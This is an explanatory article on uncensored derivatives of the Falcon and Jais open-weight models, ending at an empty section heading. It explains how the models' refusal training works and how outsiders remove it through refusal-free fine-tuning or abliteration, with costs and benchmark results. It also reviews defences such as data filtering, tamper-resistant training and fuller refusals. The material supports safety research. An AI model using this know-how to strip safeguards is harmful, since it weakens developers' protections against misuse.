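# Uncensored derivatives of the open Falcon and Jais models

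## Falcon, Jais and open-weight release

Falcon and Jais are families of large language models from Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes Falcon. Jais comes from a partnership between Inception (part of the Emirati technology group G42), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American chip maker Cerebras. TII and the Jais partners publish most of their models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models' trained numerical parameters. Some people use this access to remove refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline requests that its developer judged harmful. An uncensored derivative is a published model built from another model's weights and deliberately made not to refuse. Outside developers have published such derivatives of Falcon, and others have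 copied and repackaged them.

### Who pays for the models

Falcon has public funding. According to TII's launch notice *Falcon 3* (2024), the institute is part of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, whose secretary general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the country's president on research and advanced technology. AI in Arabia, a website that compares Arabic models, reports an initial pledge of $300 million to the Falcon Foundation, which promotes open-source AI. Jais has both public and private backing, from MBZUAI, a public university, and G42, a company that has raised $2.3 billion by the same website's count, including $1.5 billion from Microsoft. These sums went to the institutions as a whole, so they give little indication of what any one model cost.

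### The releases

TII published Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B, named for their 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, in May 2023. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Falcon had overtaken Meta's LLaMA at the top of a widely watched ranking of open models. Falcon 180B followed in September. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) reported that it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that training took roughly sixty times as much computing as for the 7B model. They ranked it among the three best language models in the world at the time, with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large.

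TII has not published a language model of that size since. Falcon 2 11B came out in May 2024. Falcon Mamba 7B, released in August 2024, replaced the usual Transformer design with one that needs less memory for long texts. TII launched Falcon 3 on 17 December 2024 in four sizes, from 1B to 10B, and advertised that it would run on a laptop. Falcon-H1, from May 2025, combined the Transformer and Mamba designs in models of up to 34B. Two offshoots of Falcon-H1 appeared on 5 January 2026. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) described the first, a compact reasoning model, as openly available. The second was an Arabic version, covered in CXO Insight Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's TII launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026).

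The latest addition, Falcon-Emirati, may not be an open release. TII announced the 7B model for the Emirati dialect in October 2026, together with a speech recogniser and a tool for reading Arabic documents. It built the model on Falcon-H1 Arabic. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) said users would access Falcon-Emirati through TII's Falcon Chat service and did not mention a download.

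The early Falcon models are weak by current standards. In its database entry *Falcon 2 11B*, the research group Epoch AI scores the model at 110 on a general capability index, where the highest score is 167, and ranks it 225th of 257 models. TII's models from May and September 2023 score 104 and 112. These scores matter when assessing the danger of an altered Falcon, because removing refusals does not make a model more capable.

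Jais began with a 13B model, which its developers described in a paper of 30 August 2023. Inception's *Jais Former Releases*, a list on Hugging Face, also includes two versions of a 30B model. Arabic Agentic AI's *Jais*, an online profile of the family, dates the first of these to November 2023 and lists 20 more models, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters, in the second half of 2024. Some of those 20 were themselves derivatives, which the Jais team made by training Meta's Llama 2 further on Arabic. Developers in this field commonly adapt other people's weights, mostly for reasons unrelated to refusals.

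MBZUAI (2025) announced the partners' Jais 2 models on 9 December 2025. *Jais 2* (Anwar, Freihat and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8B and a 70B model, both trained from scratch on Arabic, English and computer code. Jais 3 followed in October 2026. Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026) reported six open language models with 900 million to 375 billion parameters, plus a speech model that can transcribe the dialects of 19 Arab countries. MBZUAI and Inception, by then called Inception42, built them all on K2 Horizon, a general-purpose family that the university had released a month earlier. The largest Jais is about twice the size of the largest Falcon, though most people who modify models at home will care more about the small ones.

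### Weights, base models and chat models

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. A fairly short program reads a stretch of text, combines it with the weights and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them slightly for each position in the training text, so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log P(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole text.

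This first and most expensive stage produces a base model, which is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Almazrouei and colleagues contrast predicting the next word with what people want, a system that follows instructions helpfully and harmlessly. Their paper covers the first stage and leaves the rest to later work. In *Falcon-180B*, TII likewise warns users that they are getting "a raw, pretrained model" that needs more training for most purposes, and directs those who want a chatbot to a separate chat version.

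A chat model is a base model after that additional training, called fine-tuning, in which developers continue to adjust the same weights on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. For Jais 2, Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned on examples of this kind and then trained the models on preferences between better and worse replies. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to give a high probability to words like "I can't help with that" after such a request. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the grammar and general knowledge, with no separate safeguard around the model. TII labels its chat models "Instruct" as often as "Chat", and the terms mean much the same here.

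A model's size limits who can run it. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so Falcon 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes and Falcon 180B about 360. TII asks for at least 400 gigabytes of memory for the larger model, which means a server with eight specialised processors, while the smaller one runs on a consumer laptop. Quantised copies are smaller because they store each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, Falcon 7B shrinks to about 3.5 gigabytes and the 70B Jais 2 from 140 to 35, with some loss of quality. TII itself published quantised copies of Falcon 3, and volunteers make them for many other models.

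Model hubs such as Hugging Face and Ollama host these models for download. Each model there normally has a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model, how it was made, its licence and what it should not be used for. The card for Inception42's *Jais 2 8B Chat* is typical: it lists benchmark scores, followed by uses that the developers consider inappropriate, including hate speech, disinformation and illegal activity. Nothing in the software enforces what the card says.

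### What a developer gives up

The Jais 2 8B chat model is available for download, and the partners also run the 70B model as a chat service on the web and on phones, using Cerebras hardware. In the service, the weights stay on the operator's machines and users only send and receive text. The operator can therefore filter inputs and outputs, keep records, block accounts, and quickly replace the model if somebody discovers a way around its refusals.

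The controls on a hosted service don't work for a downloaded copy. The model runs on the user's own computer, offline if necessary, so the developer doesn't see the questions or answers. Any filters the operator ran around the service aren't included in the download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works, and removing the original from the hub doesn't affect copies already downloaded. Most importantly, the user can fine-tune the weights with the same methods the developer used. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, a legal instrument that depends on somebody noticing a breach and acting on it.

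Visitors to the Falcon 180B page must log in and accept TII's licence and acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses) before they can download the files. This gives TII a record of who agreed to the terms, but not of anyone who later gets a copy from those users. Hugging Face has shown 13,406 downloads of the Jais 2 8B chat model and 60 of Falcon 180B for a single month, but these figures do not measure how widely the models have spread, because they exclude copies downloaded from other accounts or hubs.

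The developers know that they are giving up control, and some of them intend to. When MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, the basis of Jais 3, it released the training data, code and method along with the weights. Eric Xing, the university's president, argued that progress depends on people being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API" (the interface through which programs use a company's hosted model). A researcher in Cairo who wants a better model of Egyptian dialect and a hobbyist who wants a model that never refuses a request both need the weights, and an open release necessarily makes them available to both.

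### Three meanings of "uncensored"

Models labelled "uncensored" on model hubs have one of three histories. An invented request helps to distinguish them: *Write a text message from a bank that gets the customer to reply with their PIN.* A chat model with working refusals would decline, and might offer to explain how to recognise this kind of scam.

The response of a base model that never learned to refuse is hard to predict. It might write the requested message, add a second task as if the request came from a worksheet, or produce an angry forum reply, since TII drew 5% of Falcon 180B's training text from conversations on Reddit and similar sites. It might even refuse, if its training text included enough chatbot transcripts. Calling such a model uncensored is accurate but not very informative, because nobody has removed anything from it.

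To train a chat model on data without refusals, someone takes a set of conversations, deletes every example in which the assistant declines or lectures, and fine-tunes a base model on the rest. The resulting model has learned to answer, so it would write the bank's message at once, in the helpful tone of any other assistant.

**A chat model with its refusals removed** starts as the developer's finished chat model, which would have refused the request. An outsider then suppresses the refusals, either by fine-tuning the model further or by editing its weights directly, a technique its users call abliteration. The modified model writes the message too.

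A user could hardly tell from the replies alone whether an outsider had built a chat model from the base model or removed the refusals from the developer's chat model. Both results are uncensored derivatives in the sense defined above, but an untouched base model is not. The difference matters considerably to the developer, because better refusal training might make the second route harder but doesn't affect the first, which never uses the developer's chat model. TII released every size of Falcon 3 as both a base model and a chat model, and Inception did the same with the 13B and 30B Jais. Anyone who wanted a Falcon 3 or an early Jais without refusals could therefore start from the base model.

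## What safety training the released models contained

Removing refusals from a chat model changes its behaviour only if the developer trained the model to refuse. The Jais partners published fairly full accounts of their safety work in 2023 and 2026, while the descriptions of Falcon 180B and Falcon 3 are much shorter. In reading all of them, it helps to distinguish safety behaviour trained into the weights, which is included in the download, from safeguards in the hosted service, which stay on the operator's servers.

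### The first Jais chat model

The 13B Jais chat model of 2023 had four protections: examples of refusal in its training data, a block of instructions at the start of each conversation, two classifiers that screened users' messages, and a keyword filter. Only the training examples affected the weights.

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning the base model on 9.7 million prompt-response pairs, 6.0 million in English and 3.7 million in Arabic. Most came from public collections of exercises, questions and chatbot conversations, many of which the team machine-translated into Arabic. Training adjusted the weights only for the words of the response, so the model learned to write replies rather than imitate the questions.

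The mixture included SafetyQA, which the team prepared itself, with 21,936 prompt-response pairs in English and 22,617 in Arabic. The prompts are ones the model should not engage with, and the team describes the responses as polite rejections. The English prompts came from two research datasets: DoNotAnswer, which according to the paper has about 6,000 questions designed to provoke harmful output, and OLID, a collection of tweets labelled for offensive language. That would leave roughly 16,000 English pairs from OLID, in which case most of the English safety data trained the model to turn away rude messages, and a much smaller part dealt with dangerous requests. For Arabic, the team translated the English material and added about 1,000 examples on religion and politics from Arabic websites.

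SafetyQA makes up 0.46% of the examples and, because its responses are longer than average, 0.87% of the response words. The real share of refusals is probably somewhat larger, because the mixture also contained 214,342 conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset meant to make assistants helpful and harmless, and nobody has counted the refusals in those. A small share of the data can still have a large effect on behaviour, so the models' behaviour has to be tested rather than inferred from these counts.

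The published evidence of that effect consists of five prompts, each with the model's reply before and after safety training. The model began to explain how to launder money undetected before the training, but declined afterwards. It also stopped suggesting teasing comments about a friend's new car, and it refused a question about how somebody's mother avoids taxes, which it had previously answered with a remark about claiming a dependent. The training evidently worked on these prompts, including some fairly harmless ones. Sahu and colleagues give no refusal rate in either language. Their "misinformation and bias" scores come from tests in which the model chooses between prewritten sentences, so they do not measure refusal.

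A safety prompt, placed at the start of a conversation, tells the model to be helpful while avoiding harmful, illegal or offensive content, to give no medical or legal advice, and to be wary of users who try to trick it. On the hosted chat site, the operator's software inserted this prompt automatically. People who download the model have to supply it themselves, and can edit it or leave it out. Inception's model card for Jais-13b-chat includes the prompt as a line of sample code and recommends using it to match the developers' results. The site's version also told the model to refuse to write verses from the Quran.

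If the classifiers or the keyword filter detected abuse or obscenity in a user's message, the user received a ready-made refusal and the message never reached Jais. The team trained the classifiers on 7,000 labelled examples and tested them on another 1,000. The hate speech classifier was right 96.6% of the time, but its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was only 81%. Both classifiers used a language model designed for Arabic, so they may have been less reliable on English messages.

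Sahu and colleagues described the filters as examples for other developers to consider. Some of the refusals on the website came from these filters, which were not part of the download. The downloaded Jais was therefore probably more permissive than the website version, even though nobody had altered it. The team warned that its measures were "not foolproof" and urged adopters to test the models further for safety before deploying them.

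### The 30B models and Jais 2

The developers disclosed less about the first 30B chat model. Inception's *Jais-30b-chat-v1* includes a similar safety prompt in its sample code and a note that the developers extended the 13B model's fine-tuning data. The extended data presumably still included SafetyQA, but the card does not describe any safety training.

Inception was more specific in its white paper on the third version of the 30B model. The instruction data of more than 10 million examples included 21,709 safety examples in English and 22,474 in Arabic, slightly fewer than for the 13B model, which is less than half the size. Where a source dataset had no suitable reply to a malicious prompt, the developers picked one from a set of prewritten responses, so very different requests could get the same refusal. The white paper's "Safety datasets and evaluations" section contains no evaluation.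 Inception also writes that Jais models "must be used with safety guardrails", which leaves these to whoever runs the model.

Jais 2 received much more safety data, in two sets. *Jais 2* reports that the team built the first by combining 30 public datasets of offensive Arabic and having a language model explain why each sentence was or was not offensive. The team discarded entries where the explanation disagreed with the original label, leaving 136,393 examples. These teach the model to recognise and discuss abusive language, but not to refuse.

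The second set has more to do with refusals. It contains about 116,000 questions and answers, 2.6 times as many as SafetyQA, and these too were written by a language model. Around 50,000 cover general risks such as malicious use, misinformation and discrimination. The other 66,000 concern the Arab world, on topics including electoral corruption, repression, minority rights, labour migration and past wars. The developers asked for challenging or accusatory questions so that the model would learn to respond safely under attack.

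On these regional topics, the model was usually meant to answer carefully. For disputes over sovereignty, the instructions called for balance, a fair account of the country's legal and historical claims, and support for peaceful solutions. For social inequality, they called for references to government programmes where relevant. The model was to refuse only if it could not follow the guidelines safely and accurately. More than half of the second set therefore mostly shapes how Jais 2 talks about politics and society. Suppressing the model's refusals would probably leave this diplomatic tone in place.

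Jais 2 also has a safety prompt that is not in the weights. The example on Inception42's card for the 8B chat model instead uses an instruction to answer in formal, clear Arabic, with no mention of safety. A developer who copies the example will run Jais 2 without the safety prompt unless they add it from the paper.

### What is known about Falcon

TII did not state that the Falcon 180B base model had any safety training. It warned that the model would reproduce stereotypes and biases common on the web, recommended "guardrails and appropriate precautions" for any production use, and listed production use without a proper risk assessment as out of scope. The base model's card does not indicate how often the 180B chat model or the smaller Instruct models refuse requests.

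Sahu and colleagues included Falcon 7B Instruct in their 2023 comparison, on one test of truthfulness and one of social stereotypes. It averaged 57.7% in English, slightly ahead of the 13B Jais chat model at 53.9%. In Arabic it scored 47.4%, almost exactly the score expected from random guessing. In both tests the model chooses between prepared answers, so even the English result is weak evidence of whether it would help with a harmful request.

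Falcon 3 had some safety training, but the available description does not show how much. NVIDIA's *falcon3-7b-instruct*, the page for its hosted copy, lists "safety" as one of five kinds of data in a fine-tuning set of 1.2 million samples. The page gives no breakdown, and the dataset is not public. The model supports English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, so its refusals may be less dependable in Arabic. NVIDIA, too, asks developers to make sure that the model meets their industry's requirements and to deal with unforeseen misuse.

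### Safety tests in Arabic

The most useful measurements of unmodified models come from the Jais 2 team, which compared its own models with Falcon-H1, earlier Jais models and others. It used the Arabic LLM Safeguard Evaluation, a benchmark of about 5,800 prompts. Roughly 2,700 are general questions on topics such as malicious use, discrimination and hazardous information, translated from Chinese into English and then into Arabic. The other 3,100 or so, written by 22 native Arabic speakers, cover sensitive issues in the region. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged each response against a list of questions, and assessed responses to the regional prompts twice, once from a government perspective and once from an opposition perspective.

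The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-5 judged safe. The "adapted" models are the ones the Jais team built from Llama 2.

| Model | General | Regional, governmental | Regional, oppositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1 7B | 81.4 | 84.8 | 92.7 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 79.9 | 83.8 | 93.6 |
| Jais adapted 7B | 73.3 | 67.4 | 86.1 |
| Jais adapted 13B | 80.4 | 81.8 | 94.8 |
| Jais adapted 70B | 80.6 | 90.5 | 97.7 |
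| Jais family 6.7B | 75.7 | 78.6 | 91.6 |
| Jais family 13B | 77.0 | 82.7 | 94.9 |
| Jais family 30B (8k) | 78.9 | 86.8 | 95.5 |
| Jais family 30B (16k) | 80.0 | 87.1 | 95.8 |
| Jais 2 8B | 80.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Jais 2 8B with safety prompt | 84.5 | 93.8 | 98.4 |
| Jais 2 70B with safety prompt | 88.0 | 99.1 | 99.8 |

The general column best shows how the models handle harmful requests. Falcon-H1 7B and Jais 2 8B scored almost the same, each giving unsafe responses to nearly one in five prompts, or about 500 of the 2,700. Neither was unusually lax or strict, since other developers' models ranged from 67% safe responses for AceGPT 8B to almost 90% for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

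The regional columns are harder to interpret because the meaning of "safe" is partly political. One of the questions put to GPT-5 is whether the response confirms the country's narrative and affirms its sovereign rights. The Jais 2 team also changed the benchmark's original scoring question, which was whether the model refused. After checking a random sample by hand, the team decided that this marked many harmless responses as unsafe. The revised question also accepts an unbiased, politically correct answer that attacks nobody. The correction seems reasonable, but the same team had designed its training data around the benchmark's list of risks and was now grading its own model. The change did not affect the general questions, where Jais 2 has no clear lead.

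Even the scores in the general column are not refusal rates, because the judge's criteria include whether the information in a response is common knowledge and whether it could harm anyone. A model can therefore pass by answering a risky-sounding question with widely known information.

The safety prompt clearly reduced unsafe responses, particularly for the larger Jais 2. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 17.2% to 12.0% on general questions, and from 11.3% to 0.9% on regional questions from the governmental perspective. The paper reports an overall reduction of more than two-thirds for this model, though the averages in its table give 63%. A substantial part of the model's measured safety therefore comes from a few paragraphs of text that a user can omit without changing the weights.

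Other published scores can look like refusal rates but measure different things. AraSafe asks a model to label about 24,000 prompts as safe or harmful. Falcon-H1 34B labels 93.7% correctly, more than either Jais 2 model, but this does not show how often it declines harmful requests. AraTrust consists of 522 multiple-choice questions. The Jais 2 8B card also reports "harmlessness" scores from AraGen, a test of Arabic writing, on which Jais 2 8B scores 68.9 and Falcon-H1 7B scores 55.8. For 13 of the 14 models listed, however, harmlessness is within a point of correctness, so the harmlessness score appears to measure mainly whether the answer was right.

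All of the response tests were in Arabic. The Jais papers and the 30B white paper contain no refusal rate for English, and results in one language may not hold in the other. The benchmark's creators had found language models considerably more vulnerable in Arabic than in English. The Jais 2 team attributes this finding largely to harmless responses being marked as unsafe. The comparison also leaves out the original 13B Jais chat model, Falcon 3 and all the Falcon chat models from 2023.

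### How much an uncensored version can change

Uncensoring a chat model lowers the share of harmful requests it refuses, and the drop can't be larger than the share the original refused. A derivative that answers every harmful request is very different from an original that refused 90% of them, but if the original refused only 20%, the derivative behaves as before on the other 80%. Both derivatives could be labeled "uncensored" and be equally willing to answer.

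For Falcon-H1 7B, the Arabic results set an upper limit on *r*. A refusal should count as a safe response, so the model refused at most about 81% of the general prompts, and fewer if some of its safe responses were answers. The unmodified model gave unsafe responses to the remaining 19%. For the 2023 Jais model and Falcon 3, the published descriptions show that *r* is above zero but do not give enough information to estimate it.

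A derivative's publisher could show how much the alteration changed refusals by giving the original and altered models the same harmful requests and reporting both refusal rates. Both runs would need the same system prompt. If Jais 2 70B ran with its safety prompt and the altered copy ran without it, part of the difference in refusal rates would come from the missing prompt.

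## Why refusals are easy to remove and what makes it harder

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse a request while leaving in place nearly everything it would need to answer. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons, for example, still has what it learned about them in pretraining. An outsider who wants the answers only has to suppress the refusal, which takes far less work than teaching a model chemistry.

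### A thin layer over what the model learned

In a 2023 passage quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Jain and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a minimal "wrapper" that hides an ability. In their account, a little more training on a related task brings the ability back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, describes safety training the same way, as often suppressing capabilities without removing them.

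Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Once a reply opens with "I cannot", the most likely continuation is a refusal. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) prints replies from Llama 2's chat version to questions about intercepting Wi-Fi traffic, organised shoplifting and breaking into cryptocurrency wallets, and all three begin with "I cannot provide".

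A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for patterns in those numbers that accompany a particular behaviour. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one such pattern, which they call a direction. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company Thinking Machines explains how it decides on releases, cites this finding and the one about opening tokens as evidence that refusals are shallow. The company adds that researchers could discover these weaknesses only because they had open weights to study.

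An outsider can remove refusals cheaply, either by retraining the model or by editing its weights directly (abliteration). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of the 70B Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing. Refusals can also weaken by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data erodes them. A firm that adapts a chat model to its own documents may therefore end up with one that refuses less.

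The largest models are harder to alter because retraining and running them takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication of the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But once a single skilled team alters a model and publishes it, ordinary users can download and run it.

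### What removal does to a model's ability

Removing an ordinary chat model's refusals does little harm to its general ability. Abu Shairah and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia edited the weights of three small chat models and asked each one 550 harmful questions. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 20.7% for the 7B Llama 2, and from about 93% to about 15% for two Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. The edited Llama 2 became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, but the Qwen models hardly changed.

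Retraining can remove refusals more thoroughly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, retrained a copy to remove its refusals. The copy refused almost no unsafe prompts, and with some care the team preserved its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

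The altered model's usefulness depends on what it could do before. Writing a fake bank message that asks for a customer's PIN takes no special knowledge, so any competent chat model can do it once it stops refusing. Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol is much harder, and OpenAI's altered gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at this even after extra training aimed at that skill. On such a task, a model without refusals will try to answer but may be wrong.

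Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability when their safeguards are removed. Uncensoring Falcon 7B should therefore add much less dangerous capability than uncensoring the largest Jais 3 model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Nobody can recover knowledge that a model never acquired. Data filtering relies on this: the developer removes text about dangerous subjects before pretraining begins.

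O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested the idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a list, and more than 90% of documents passed. In one version, a small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to discard. The strictest version discarded everything the word search had flagged, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The team then trained several 6.9B models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without.

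The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subject. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them on relevant scientific writing. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (each step adjusts the weights once, based on a small batch of text) and 300 million tokens, over ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining.

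One of those later defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it, but the same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the summary of a relevant paper along with each question, the models answered well. They argue that this adds little danger, since anyone able to find the paper could read it without a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) are less sure in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Human experts search for technical answers more effectively than beginners, so a model trained on the subject may also search better than one that was not, but they know of no test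 of this on large models. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the supplied summaries, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared versions of gpt-oss and o4-mini with refusals removed. o4-mini is an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology. O'Brien's team had discarded every flagged document, which may explain its much better results, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

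Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can durably limit knowledge of a whole scientific field, but that it does not produce a lasting tendency to avoid toxic language or to refuse. It would not prevent the bank message, because a model learns to write persuasive, official-sounding prose from a vast amount of innocent text. Hacking knowledge is also difficult to filter out because it overlaps closely with the knowledge used to defend computer systems. A filter based on a list of English terms would also miss the same material in Arabic, a serious gap for a bilingual model like Jais.

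*DETER*, from the Swiss university EPFL, adds a second step to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical text from the pretraining data and, at intervals during training, also pushed the weights away from predicting such text. To bring a 1B model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would then need over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn. This trade-off improved with model size, but a 1B model is far smaller than Falcon 180B, and the experiment does not show that the method works at that scale.

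Some developers of specialised biological models already filter their pretraining data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of the genetic model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The makers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins.

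A developer has to decide on data filtering before pretraining, when the drawbacks are hardest to judge. If the filter removes too much or too little, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. A team that starts from another developer's weights, as the Jais team did with Llama 2, also inherits that developer's choice of data.

### Training meant to survive tampering

After pretraining, a developer can still try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. Some methods simulate an attack during training. They alter a copy of the model as an outsider might, then adjust the original so that copies altered this way still fail at harmful tasks. Other methods, known as unlearning, try to erase particular knowledge from the weights.

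These defences usually perform much better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Developers of new methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, even the best withstood only several hundred training steps. Unlearning has done particularly badly. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject broke leading methods. In such cases, unlearning had hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights.

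Part of the discrepancy comes from how researchers test. A developer may train a model to resist one narrow class of attacks and then test it on similar ones, while an outsider can try different ones. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of realistic, reproducible evaluation in the field, because studies use different attacks and metrics and make different assumptions about the attacker. It offers a shared set of tests, which so far covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

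More durable safeguards also tend to make a model less useful. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that withstand several rounds of retraining often damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien's team left the well-known method TAR out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. In earlier tests, TAR had also made models less fluent and still held up poorly against fine-tuning.

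Even a large improvement, such as a model that resists thousands of training steps, might not deter many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Assembling suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than computing, particularly for specialised subjects, but they consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker.

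### Fuller refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues at KAUST tried a simpler defence, which was to change what the model says when it refuses. They suspected that direct editing works so well because ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which concentrates the behaviour in one internal pattern that is easy to isolate. Longer and more varied refusals might spread the behaviour across many patterns.

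Researchers used GPT-4o to write new responses to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each response begins with a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and an explanation of why helping would be wrong. For example, the response to a question about faking email addresses for a scam explains what email spoofing is, then declines to give techniques and mentions identity theft and financial loss. The researchers added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the models useful, and fine-tuned three chat models on the full set. They then edited the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models to suppress refusal.

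The table shows the percentage of harmful questions refused and the MMLU score, each before and after editing.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary refusals | 100.0 | 20.7 | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary refusals | 93.1 | 15.1 | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 90.9 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
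| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary refusals | 93.8 | 13.6 | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fuller refusals | 100.0 | 96.7 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Editing removed most ordinary refusals but left most of the fuller ones intact. The defence lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points, while editing the defended models took about five points off two of them. This favours the defence because the attacker ends up with a worse model that still refuses.

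The refusal scores may somewhat overstate how well the defence works. Another language model sorted the responses into safe and unsafe, and a garbled reply could count as safe. After editing, about 11% of the defended Llama 2's responses were no longer coherent, so its 92.7% refusal score may include some of these. The 3B Qwen model remained almost entirely coherent, so this cannot explain its result.

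The team's explanation of why the defence works is less convincing than the refusal rates. The researchers measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in a model's internal representation, and found that editing reduced it less in the defended models. In the 1.5B Qwen model, it shrank by 38% with ordinary refusals and by 13% with the fuller ones. But this distance alone does not determine whether a model refuses. For Llama 2, the distance after editing was 61 in the defended model, which still refused, and 83 in the ordinary one, which mostly did not.

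A more important limit is that the experiment tested direct editing, not retraining. The defence is itself applied through fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning can gradually undo it. It might still suit a developer who wants to stop the easiest kind of alteration, since it needs only 10,000 examples and no change to pretraining. The third 30B Jais model was trained partly on prewritten refusals, the uniform kind that this defence is designed to avoid.

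A newer defence against editing had smaller effects. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) altered models' weights to disguise the internal signal for refusal. After an attack, Llama 3 8B's refusal score was only 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it. The gain for Google's Gemma 2 9B was 14.70 points, but the defence reduced that model's usefulness more, and the share of harmful replies stayed about the same. These figures are not directly comparable with KAUST's because the models and attacks differ.

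### How expert reviews rate the defences

The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of research chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from 30 countries. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, published in November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature". They reported that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse unlearning, while filtering looked more robust.

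Later reviews are no more optimistic. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), says filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, but may also weaken beneficial abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls open-weight safeguards "relatively easy to remove".

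Tse and colleagues reached a similar judgement in November 2026, ranking filtering among the most durable defences available and saying that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of possible tampering. Their assessment carries some weight because Z.AI releases open-weight models and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Testing a model with its refusals gone

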